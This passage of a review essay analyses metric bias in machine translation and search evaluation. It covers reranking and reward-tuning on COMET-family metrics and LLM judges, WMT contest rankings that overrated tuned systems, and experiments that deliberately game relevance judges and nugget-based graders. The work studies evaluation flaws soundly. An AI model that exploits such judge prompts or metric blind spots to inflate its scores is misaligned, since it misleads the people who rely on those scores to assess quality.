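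That conclusion is too strong for some of their results. MBR maximises the selection metric, so that metric should gain most even when the improvement is entirely real. Selecting with chrF raised all six evaluation metrics. Selecting with COMET raised five and lowered BLEU by only 0.5 points, whereas BLEU fell by more than 4 points in the Tower experiment. M2M100 is a much weaker model, so its output may have had more room to improve.

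In the same study, Soetedjo and colleagues also calculated the best score on each metric that could be obtained by choosing from the pool using the human reference. Without that reference, MBR with COMET achieved 75% of the possible gain in COMET, while MBR with BLEU achieved 5% of the possible gain in BLEU. COMET scores evidently depend much less on the exact wording of the reference than BLEU scores do. This could be because, whatever the reference, COMET scores good translations highly or because it makes the same errors. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because it used only automatic metrics.

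### Filtering and tuning

Metrics disagreed less in Pombal and colleagues' experiments with filtered training data, although the filters selected very different examples. For any two filters, at most about 3% of the sentence pairs selected by either were selected by both, and xCOMET and MetricX selected almost none of the same pairs.

The results for English to German were more uneven than those for English to Chinese. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection came first on nearly every metric, including both versions of xCOMET. Training on xCOMET's own selection instead of random data lowered BLEU from 21.0 to 16.2 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5, but raised the reference-based xCOMET score from 62.3 to 64.9. A team that looked only at xCOMET would have mistaken this failed filter for a modest success. Indirect interference is generally weaker, but it can still reverse a comparison.

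It makes sense that filtering distorts scores less than reranking. A reranker uses the metric to choose each output, so it favors candidates that the metric overrates. A filter only changes the examples a model learns from, and the model may not pick up the metric's biases from them.

Tuning a model directly on a metric tests the metric more severely than reranking does. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) reproduced a method that trains Qwen2.5 models by rewarding translations that score well on a large version of CometKiwi. For English to Chinese, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model's xCOMET score rose to 78.0, from 73.6 for a single sample from the original model, while its BLEU score fell from 35.2 to 27.8. The tuned 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the original on all five reported metrics, including xCOMET,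 so a metric can also be a poor guide in training without inflating the model's scores.

### Human gains with up to 1,024 candidates

Tan and colleagues' main experiment seems to contradict the Gemini results. They had five sizes of Qwen2.5 translate texts from the 2024 WMT contest and used a 2022 version of CometKiwi to select among the translations. Four bilingual annotators then rated English-to-Japanese translations under ESA. For each model size, they scored 50 segments under two conditions, a single random sample and the sample with the highest CometKiwi score out of 1,024.

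| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Reranking raised scores at every model size, and the human reference translation averaged 73.5. Small differences are unreliable with only 50 segments, so the 7-billion-parameter model's single samples probably scored below the 3-billion-parameter model's by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain gains at all five sizes, some of them very large.

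Tan and colleagues go further, claiming that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with a single candidate, often by a wide margin. Their figures support this only in part. The reranked 3-billion-parameter model beat single samples from the 7- and 14-billion models but not from the 32-billion one. The reranked 14-billion model beat the 72-billion one by just 0.4 points.

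That last comparison, between a weaker system with reranking and a stronger one without it, is the kind that metric bias distorts. For English to Chinese, xCOMET scored the reranked 14-billion model 2.8 points higher than a single sample from the 72-billion one. MetricX also favored the reranked model, but BLEU scored it 2.9 points lower. The human scores for Japanese suggest that the two are about equal. Those scores aren't a direct check of the metrics, because the languages differ, but they are a reason to doubt a related claim in the same paper, that the 14-billion model needs only about eight candidates to match or slightly exceed the 72-billion one. That claim rests on learned metrics, and the annotators saw no translations chosen from eight candidates.

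The human scores also cannot show whether 1,024 candidates were better than eight or sixteen. They cover only two points on the curve, so they would not reveal whether true quality had peaked between those points and started to fall.

For English to Chinese, Tan and colleagues report results for one, eight and 1,024 candidates at four model sizes. Between 28% and 44% of the total gain in xCOMET came after the eighth candidate, as did 27% to 33% of the gain in MetricX. For Remedy, a newer metric trained on human preferences between translations, the share was only 11% to 17%, and BLEU stayed level or fell slightly. xCOMET belongs to the same family as the selection metric, so some of its late gains may well be bias. Or Remedy may just be less sensitive to differences between good translations.

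### Icelandic translations that turned into Chinese

Tan and colleagues also tested English to Icelandic, which has much less training data. Scores on the learned metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates increased, but BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest.

The lexical metrics were right in this case. The models often mixed other languages into their Icelandic, and selection made this worse. For one source text about prison oversight, a single sample was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The best of 256 candidates had a long passage in Chinese in the middle and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

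When a model writes poor Icelandic, a fluent Chinese translation may be the best text in the pool on any measure that ignores the requested language. It may also be one of the rare bad candidates with high scores that, in theory, make larger pools dangerous.

Tan and colleagues' learned evaluation metrics failed to detect text in the wrong language even with an Icelandic reference, so checking with several of them would have given false reassurance. *In the Blind* (2026) reports the same fault in a pool of translations from 26 systems. QE metrics ranked fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations, so the selection procedure needed a separate rule about the language.

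### Why the human results differ

Setting the human evaluations side by side makes some of the differences between them easier to see.

| System | Selection | Compared with | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375-million-parameter model, English to German | MBR with BLEURT | Beam search | Better |
| Same model | Best of 1,000 with COMET-QE | Beam search | Worse |
| 93-million-parameter model, English to German | MBR with BLEURT | Beam search | Worse |
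| Gemini 1.0 Pro, six language pairs | A single metric, 128 samples | Greedy decoding | Not generally better, sometimes worse |
| Qwen2.5 models, English to Japanese | Best of 1,024 with CometKiwi | One random sample | Better |

The third column probably explains much of the conflict between the last two rows. A random sample includes some unlikely word choices that greedy decoding would avoid, so it is usually the worse translation. Part of the gain that Tan and colleagues measured may only have offset the damage done by sampling. Their BLEU scores fit this explanation, since BLEU was no lower with 1,024 candidates than with one, but fell a long way in the experiments that started from greedy decoding or beam search.

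The same is true in the normal model. Its true gain is the improvement over the average candidate, which is roughly what the Qwen experiment measured. The improvement over greedy decoding is that gain minus greedy decoding's own lead over the average candidate. When the candidates are similar in quality, the lead can easily be larger than the gain. Reranking can therefore do worse than greedy decoding even if the metric has no special blind spot and true quality never declines as the pool grows.

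The strength of the base system also matters, but it works in two directions. A weak system has more to gain, and the gains in the Qwen experiment shrank from around 20 points for the smallest models to around 5 for the largest. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found something similar for individual sentences, which tended to gain more from a large pool when the model was less certain about its next words. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 with COMET-22 used for both selection and evaluation. It was lower but still positive, at 0.35 to 0.43, with CometKiwi used for selection and COMET-22 for evaluation. The researchers point out that the difference may partly reflect interference.

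On the other hand, a weak system fills the pool with bad candidates, and the metric may wrongly give some of them high scores. This seems to have happened with the 93-million-parameter model and the Icelandic translations, but not with the small Qwen models in Japanese. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues left out the least probable tokens when sampling, while Freitag and colleagues sampled without restriction. Another is that even the smallest Qwen model is over 30 times the size of the 93-million-parameter model. The baseline was also a single random sample, which was easier for reranking to improve on.

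Differences between metrics are harder to isolate, because no two of these studies differ only in the metric. The clearest comparison comes from Freitag and colleagues, where the same 1,000 samples gave better translations with BLEURT and worse ones with COMET-QE. Even there, BLEURT had the advantage of being used with MBR, which penalizes outliers. CometKiwi, a later QE metric than either version of COMET-QE, did well on Japanese without MBR, but with a more careful sampling method.

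These human ratings also cover a narrow range of texts and languages. For reranking whole documents, *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) tested several pool sizes and found no clear point at which the gains stopped. It lists its lack of human evaluation as a limit on what it could establish about overfitting. A good reranker and an overfitted one would both produce metric gains that keep growing.

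## How metric-tuned systems fared in public translation rankings

Most of the experiments so far compared ways of choosing outputs from one model. Public contests are harder to judge because they compare systems that different teams built in different ways. The longest-running is the general translation contest at WMT, a yearly event that began in 2006. The organisers release new texts, teams submit translations, and the organisers add output from commercial services and large language models. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers first ranked all the entries with metrics, then had paid annotators score the more promising ones. Comparing the two rankings for the entries that annotators scored shows which systems the metrics overrated.

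### Tower at WMT24

In 2024, Unbabel, the company that developed COMET, entered a 70-billion-parameter version of its translation model Tower-v2, which used COMET for MBR decoding. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that it came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Human annotators put it in the winning group for eight of them. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a general-purpose language model that the organisers added for comparison, was in the winning group for nine.

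The organisers think the likely cause is that they also ranked the systems with COMET. This is direct metric interference. Pombal and colleagues also found that COMET overrated the Tower system in their analysis of the same contest, described earlier.

The error was fairly small, though. Tower was the best of the systems teams submitted, so the metrics ranked a strong system first but exaggerated its lead. Counting wins also hides part of the exaggeration, because several systems can share the winning group in the human ranking, while the automatic ranking always had a single leader.

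### How AutoRank combined five metrics

The contest grew to 36 teams and 60 systems in 2025, and the organisers used a wider mix of metrics. They call the procedure AutoRank. For most languages it combines five metrics from three families:

- two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which score translations without a reference using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA
- two learned metrics that use a human reference, MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and xCOMET-XL
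- one QE metric, CometKiwi-XL

The organisers hoped that the families' weaknesses would offset one another. For example, metrics that use references are less reliable when a reference is poor, and QE metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

AutoRank first averages each metric's scores over all the paragraphs that a system translated. It then puts the metrics on a common scale. If x is a system's average on one metric, its scaled score is

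z = (x − median) / (highest − 25th percentile)

where the median, the highest score and the 25th percentile come from all the systems for that language pair. Dividing by the full range would let one terrible system squeeze all the good ones together. The third step averages the five scaled scores with equal weights. Finally, AutoRank stretches the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. The results are not whole-number ranks, because the last step preserves the distances between systems.

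For example, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* lists 37 systems for English to Egyptian Arabic. Their median xCOMET-XL score was 0.247, and the 25th percentile was 0.220. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest score, 0.388, so its scaled score is (0.388 − 0.247) / (0.388 − 0.220) = 0.84. The table compares it with GPT-4.1.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Scaled | GPT-4.1 | Scaled |
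|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.80 | 0.534 | −0.14 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | −5.7 | 0.67 | −7.8 | 0.17 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.84 | 0.265 | 0.11 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 0.40 | 78.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 0.38 | 84.1 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.62 | | 0.27 |

The worst system averaged −1.68. GPT-4.1's AutoRank is therefore 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.27) / (0.62 + 1.68), or about 6.5, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's is 1.

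Human annotators later gave GPT-4.1 77.0 points out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2. Both LLM judges had also scored GPT-4.1 higher. One of them was GPT-4.1 itself, which may have been biased toward its own translations, but the other, Command A, gave the same ranking. The three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher by wider margins, and because the judges and metrics were weighted equally, the combined score put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead.

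### Shy-hunyuan-MT in 16 language pairs

Shy-hunyuan-MT has 7 billion parameters and builds on Hunyuan, a language model from the Chinese company Tencent. Its developers trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several translations of a text and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The rewards came from xCOMET-XXL and from the language model DeepSeek V3, which was given the GEMBA judge prompt. The organisers' overview of the entries lists no reranking step for this system, so it is a case of indirect interference, through training. AutoRank used close variants of both reward sources, a smaller xCOMET and GEMBA with two other language models.

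People rated systems in 16 language pairs, and AutoRank had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of them. The table shows some of its human results from the official tables of Kocmi and colleagues. A place such as 8–12 means the annotators' scores could not reliably separate the system from its neighbours in that range. The places count the human translation as an entry. The Korean scores use MQM, where 0 is perfect, and the scores for the other languages use ESA.

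| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | −2.5 | −2.7 | 1–3 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

For Korean, this small model shared first place with the human translation and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Czech and Russian, only Gemini beat it, and it finished ahead of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It won in 10 language pairs among the systems small and open enough for WMT's constrained track. Its high metric scores therefore correctly indicated that it translates very well.

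Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the human ranking and reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Among the major languages, the human and automatic rankings differed most clearly for Japanese. AutoRank's top two systems there were Shy-hunyuan-MT, which the annotators placed 8th–12th, and In2x, which used MBR decoding and which they placed 9th–16th. Mistral-Medium, with an AutoRank of only 5.5, finished 2nd–5th in the human ranking.

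Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training rewards caused the discrepancy, and note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. But Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that reranked with MBR and QE, did not drop. It had an AutoRank of 4.2 for English to Chinese, and the annotators ranked it first, just ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT.

Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in every pair except English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The organisers used only chrF++ there because nobody had established that the learned metrics work for Bhojpuri. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 systems, and the annotators gave it 1.7 points, the lowest score of any system they rated. This is only weak evidence that a lexical metric is less likely to overrate a metric-tuned system, because the organisers also used chrF++ alone for Maasai, a language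 of Kenya and Tanzania, and Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first there but sixth in the human evaluation. The Maasai result is hard to interpret, since even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

### The Arabic result

Metric tuning can explain only part of the failure in Egyptian Arabic, where the 3.2 points look like the worst case of metric bias in the contest. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and annotators evidently treated this as a near-total failure. The three Arabic annotators agreed with each other more than the annotators of any other language, with a correlation of 0.96.

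Systems with no known metric tuning failed in the same way. The general-purpose model AyaExpanse-8B scored 2.0 and an anonymised commercial service scored 1.7, so Shy-hunyuan-MT might have done no better even if its developers had never used a metric in training.

The metrics ranked such systems at the top. CometKiwi's ranking disagreed badly with the human scores. Of the 18 systems that people rated, seven had CometKiwi scores below 0.587, and all seven received at least 36 points from people. Of the 11 systems with higher CometKiwi scores, nine received less than 4 points. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify the target language, and CometKiwi probably scored Standard Arabic higher because it was more common in the training data.

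If metrics score Standard Arabic higher than the dialect, a system tuned on them could also learn to stop using the dialect. One pair of systems at WMT25 offers some evidence of this.

### One model with and without tuning

Two versions of Command A, a language model with 111 billion parameters, took part. The organisers ran the ordinary model with a simple prompt, and a team submitted CommandA-WMT, which added preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Annotators rated both versions in eight language pairs. A lower AutoRank is better.

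| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, ordinary | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
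| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank ranked the tuned version higher every time. People gave it higher scores in six of the eight pairs, so the changes usually helped, though the differences for Korean and Maasai are too small to mean much. For Czech to German, the tuned version was significantly worse. For Arabic, it lost more than half its points, as we would expect if tuning had pushed its output towards the standard language.

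The size of the metric gain did not indicate whether the translations had improved. AutoRank improved by 3.3 for Czech to Ukrainian, where people preferred the tuned version, and by 2.7 for Czech to German, where they preferred the ordinary one.

This comparison holds the underlying model fixed, which few comparisons in the contest do. But it isn't a controlled experiment, since tuning, MBR and reasoning all changed at once and the two versions may have used different prompts. Command A was also one of AutoRank's judges.

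### When the judges become a training target

The organisers included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* notes that some participants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a reward model. Adding a judge does less to reduce this bias when teams have also trained their systems to score well on it.

The protection remained in 2025. For English to Czech, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini; xCOMET gave them 0.639 and 0.574 respectively. The GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 91.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 89.4, while Command A scored them almost equally. The annotators rated Gemini higher, at 88.7 to 87.1. Shy-hunyuan-MT had been trained on GEMBA scores from DeepSeek V3, a different model from either judge, so some of the judges' errors may have differed from those in its training scores.

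The judges' advantage was larger for Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system that used MBR and QE. In English to Czech, AutoRank, which averages the metrics, placed Laniqo slightly ahead of Claude 4, at 8.8 against 9.0 (lower is better). The average hid a disagreement between xCOMET, which ranked Laniqo second among all the systems, and the GPT-4.1 judge, which scored it 13 points below Claude. The annotators found almost the same gap as the judge, scoring Laniqo 66.1 and Claude 79.6.

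LLM judges have other weaknesses. Command A officially supports only 23 languages and wasn't optimised for Icelandic. It scored the Icelandic human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although annotators ranked that translation above every system. Replacing the learned metrics with these two judges would have avoided some errors but introduced others.

A mixture of metrics can be unfair even when the metrics often disagree. Kocmi and colleagues divided each paragraph's translations into ten groups, from worst to best, according to each metric. In 24% of cases, the metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart. Most of this disagreement cancels out over a whole test set, but a shared bias toward tuned systems remains.

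### Systems that people never saw

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems the annotators saw. For each language pair, they first admitted the eight constrained systems that ranked highest, then filled the remaining places, usually ten, with the highest-ranked of the other systems. Between 9 and 25 systems per language pair were left out, and their AutoRank was their official result.

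Annotators can move down a system that the metrics overrated, as they did with Shy-hunyuan-MT, but a system that the metrics underrated may be excluded before human evaluation. The official results therefore show many systems that fell after human evaluation, but not how many of the excluded systems would have risen.

In Egyptian Arabic, Command A nearly missed human evaluation because of its automatic score. It took the last of the ten open places with a preliminary AutoRank of 8.3, while the next system, AyaExpanse-32B, missed out with 8.4. People then rated Command A second among all the machine systems. Had its AutoRank been slightly worse, the official results would have put it below systems that scored less than 4 points.

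IRB-MT, a 12-billion-parameter system, had a preliminary AutoRank of 10.8 and entered the human evaluation only because of the places for constrained systems. Annotators gave it 51.9, a higher score than they gave 11 systems that AutoRank had placed above it. Three larger models with similar AutoRank values, Qwen3-235B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-4-Maverick, were not eligible for those places, so annotators never rated their translations, which may have been just as good.

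Arabic is an extreme case, and for other languages the cutoff probably excluded mostly weak systems. For English to Chinese, the four rated systems with the worst AutoRank values also took the last four places in the annotators' ranking, so a system that just missed the cutoff was unlikely to have come first.

Using metric scores to choose which systems get human evaluation can still distort later research. Researchers use WMT's human scores to test metrics, but those scores don't cover the systems excluded for low metric scores. The systems that a metric underrates most are therefore the least likely to appear in the data used to find its errors. Teams also have an incentive to raise their metric scores, since higher scores improve their chances of getting a human evaluation.

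### WMT26

Under its 2026 rules, WMT planned to have annotators rate nearly every system. If there were an extreme number of entries, the organisers might drop the weakest unconstrained systems but would keep all the constrained ones. They planned to use "dynamic sampling" to make the workload manageable, and to have annotators compare several translations at once. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the official findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which suggests that the organisers kept to the plan.

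These rules largely remove the gate. They also remove the preliminary automatic ranking, so the contest no longer routinely makes the comparison that exposed Tower and Shy-hunyuan-MT. Some evidence about 2026 comes instead from the parallel contest for evaluation tools. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces that contest's results for eight translation directions. The system-level score in the table measures how closely a metric's confidence that one system is better than another matches the human raters' confidence, across pairs of systems. The segment-level score measures how well a metric predicts differences between translations of the same text. Both have a maximum of 1.

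| Metric | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Simple character matching ranked the systems better than three learned metrics, including xCOMET-XXL, which had supplied part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward the year before. We would expect this if many entrants had tuned their systems on learned metrics.

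Other explanations are possible. WMT encouraged translators to produce the 2026 references by correcting machine translations. This could favour chrF, because the references would share more wording with the systems' output. Entrants also had to follow instructions about tone, terminology or file format, and a metric that isn't given the instructions can't measure whether a translation followed them. The scores are averages over all the systems, so they don't show whether the metric-tuned ones were again overrated.

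The LLM judges did best, and developers now rely on them more. Wu and colleagues used one to choose their whole WMT26 submission. Tencent's team built a set of judges called TransRubric to measure and guide its models' development. On most of the WMT26 test set, TransRubric scored the new Hy-MT3 model 12.6 points above its predecessor, while GEMBA running on a different language model scored it 5.7 points above.

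That difference may only reflect the two measures' scales. GPT-6.1-Sol, which Tencent did not build, led the same predecessor by 16.5 points on TransRubric and 6.3 on GEMBA. Hy-MT3 closed about 77% of that gap on TransRubric, Tencent's own measure, and 90% on GEMBA, so these results show no sign that TransRubric favours Tencent's model.

In a separate test, TransRubric's scores over ten runs on the same translation varied much less than the scores of ten professional annotators, with average standard deviations of 3.3 and 15.6 points. Tencent's team presents this consistency as an advantage, but it has a drawback for comparing systems, because averaging partly cancels the errors of different annotators but not the errors a judge repeats. TransRubric agreed with the experts' preferences on 59.9% of translation pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator, so it was somewhat more accurate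 than a single person but still wrong often enough that a system could exploit its errors.

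## The same effect in search, code generation and the choice of trained models

Metric bias can arise outside translation too, wherever the same imperfect score is used both to select an output and to measure its quality. Search engines are a close parallel, but they choose among documents instead of translations. A fast first stage retrieves perhaps 100 or 1,000 documents for a query, and a slower model, the reranker, puts them in order. To compare search systems, researchers need to know which documents are relevant. At TREC, a yearly series of search contests, assessors from the US standards institute NIST have traditionally read the documents to judge this. Researchers now often use an LLM judge instead, although the reranker may be a similar model that also judges relevance.

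### The case for automatic relevance judgments

Much of the recent debate concerns a test at TREC 2024, reported by Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to answering it). UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 queries, and NIST's assessors independently graded passages for 27 of them. On those 27, the two sets of grades ranked 77 entries from 19 teams in a similar order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order for every pair. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judgments for ranking systems in contests of this kind. They found no obvious benefit from having people check or correct its grades.

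Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that the correlation of 0.89 depends partly on weak systems that any method would place at the bottom. To show progress, a researcher has to beat the best systems, and among the 20 that human assessors ranked highest, the correlation was 0.51. At that level, UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about 24% of pairs differently.

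The contest also included an entry that Clarke's team designed to exploit an automatic judge. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 search runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs. This entry came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz reranked every team's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored them with the same grades, to see what would happen if everyone did something similar. The table shows how well UMBRELA's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking.

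| Systems compared | Original results | Reranked by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reranked systems, the correlation was −0.40, but that comes from only ten pairs of systems. The correlation fell only slightly for the top 20, so most of the disagreement there existed before the reranking. Giving every system the same last step also makes the systems more alike, which would lower the correlations even if UMBRELA's errors stayed the same.

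The inflated scores are clearer evidence. The usual measure, NDCG, adds up the grades of the top results, giving more weight to higher positions, and divides by the best possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Twelve of the reranked systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones. This is direct metric interference, because UMBRELA's grades were used both to sort the documents and to score the result.

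The same experiment also supports using LLM judges to rank documents, because reranking with UMBRELA's grades consistently raised the human scores too. In the contest, a second entry from Clarke's team reranked the organisers' baseline with an LLM prompt and moved it from ninth place to fourth under human assessment. As in translation, a judge may be useful for picking results but unsuitable for comparing a system that uses it with one that doesn't.

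### Gemini as a judge of other rankers

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested more directly whether LLM judges favour LLM rankers. They reordered the first 100 passages that BM25, a keyword-matching method, found for each query in the TREC 2019 and 2020 tests. Some rerankers were language models, and others were "oracles" that sorted the passages by the human grades, either perfectly or with deliberate mistakes. They then scored each ranking using the human grades and using judgments from several Gemini models. The table gives NDCG for the top ten results for the 2019 queries.

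| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini v1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, trained to rank | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| FLAN-UL2, comparing pairs | 0.734 | 0.928 |
| Gemini v1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle, one pair of results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Oracle, no mistakes | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Both of these oracles ranked above every language model when humans did the grading, but below every one when Gemini did. Balog and colleagues describe this as a clear and substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

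That reading is a little too strong, because the human scores also suffer from interference. The oracles sort passages by the same human grades that are then used to score them, so any mistakes in those grades count in the oracles' favour. The gap between the two columns therefore combines Gemini's bias towards LLM rankers with the oracles' advantage under human grades. Gemini's grades didn't exaggerate RankT5's lead over BM25, which was built with neither an LLM nor the human grades. The lead was 0.225 on human grades and 0.204 on Gemini's, although Gemini's leniency also left less room at the top of the scale.

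A comparison without oracles gives better evidence. FLAN-UL2 and Gemini v1.5 Flash both ranked passages by comparing them in pairs. Human grades showed no significant difference between the two rankers in either year, though FLAN-UL2 was slightly ahead in 2020, at 0.718 to 0.699. The Gemini v1.5 Pro judge scored the Gemini ranker significantly higher in both years, but by less than two points each time. This bias toward its own model family would therefore matter mainly when two systems are close.

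The researchers also tested whether Gemini gives higher grades to AI-written text in general. Gemini v1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in a sample of 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini v1.5 Pro graded the rewritten versions no higher than the originals. The preference in this experiment seems to come from how the models judge relevance, since the rankers and judges worked with the same human-written passages.

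### Rerankers that grade themselves

In translation, metrics from the same family tend to share errors. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in search in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*. They turned eight rerankers from three families into judges by converting their scores into "relevant" or "not relevant" labels. Each judge then ranked nine systems: BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the rerankers.

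Each judge tended to rate the reranker it was built on highest and others from the same family next. The RankLLaMA-7B judge put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while the RankLLaMA-13B judge reversed the two. Judges from the RankLLaMA and monoT5 families also rated each other's rerankers well above those from Rank1, a family that writes out its reasoning before deciding, and sometimes scored Rank1 close to plain BM25.

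These judges would have passed the usual check, which compares a judge's ranking of systems with the human one. On the 37 entries from TREC 2019, RankLLaMA-7B's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking, the same as UMBRELA's on the 2024 entries. A judge can therefore agree closely with the human ranking on dozens of older systems that have little in common with it and still rank its own family first when that family is included.

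Human grades can also bias the comparison in this experiment. Assessors at TREC read only passages that the original entrants had ranked highly. On the 2021 queries, they had judged 97% of RankLLaMA-7B's top ten passages but only 76% of Rank1-7B's. Meng and colleagues think that many of Rank1's unjudged passages were relevant, so its score under the official grades is probably too low. Balog and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out unjudged passages.

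When an LLM writes both the queries and the relevance labels, the bias could come from either. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found little or no bias towards LLM-based systems in a collection with queries written by T5 and GPT-4. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that synthetic collections often did overrate these systems, especially when the relevance labels were synthetic too. The labels seem to be the larger problem, though the 2025 paper also found that GPT-4 favoured queries similar to its own.

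### What defenders of LLM judges can answer

A good reply to the critics is that the human assessors aren't the users. Balog and colleagues describe work at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where an LLM matched real searchers' feedback about what they wanted substantially better than outside human judges did. Upadhyay and colleagues also found passages on which they agreed more with UMBRELA than with NIST's assessors. If some human grades are wrong, part of the disagreement counted against LLM judges comes from human error.

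This defence is stronger for average accuracy than for comparing systems. There is reason to expect a GPT-based judge's mistakes to favour GPT-based rankers, but no reason to expect this of a human assessor who misreads a query. Bing also keeps checking the LLM's labels against those of trained assessors.

Newer results are mixed. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports 36 attempts to reproduce human relevance judgments automatically, of which the best agreed with people at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34. A ranking of systems can still be accurate when agreement on single passages is low, because unrelated errors cancel out over many queries. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on Brazilian Portuguese documents, found that an LLM judge rated documents too generously but could still be used to compare systems by NDCG or by the position of the first relevant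 result. It was inadequate for measures that only count the relevant documents in the top ten, presumably because each wrongly accepted document adds as much to the count as a correct one, whatever its position.

Systems that write an answer instead of listing documents can depend more closely on the judge. Some evaluations check whether a report contains certain facts, called nuggets, that assessors have written as questions and answers. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built Crucible, a system that makes up its own list of nuggets and writes sentences to cover them. Some versions also ran each sentence through the judge's own prompts and discarded the sentences that failed. Another version received the assessors' actual nuggets, to simulate a system that guesses them all. Dietz and colleagues report that a system can get near-perfect scores when it knows or can predict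 parts of the evaluation.

Giving a system the full list of nuggets is like giving a student the exam questions, so this version shows the worst case. The milder version seems more likely in practice, because developers may use a published judge prompt to improve their answers without intending to game a contest. The experiment covers only 19 report requests because Dietz and colleagues knew of no other public test of this kind whose nuggets people had written without help from an LLM.

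### Code that passes incomplete tests

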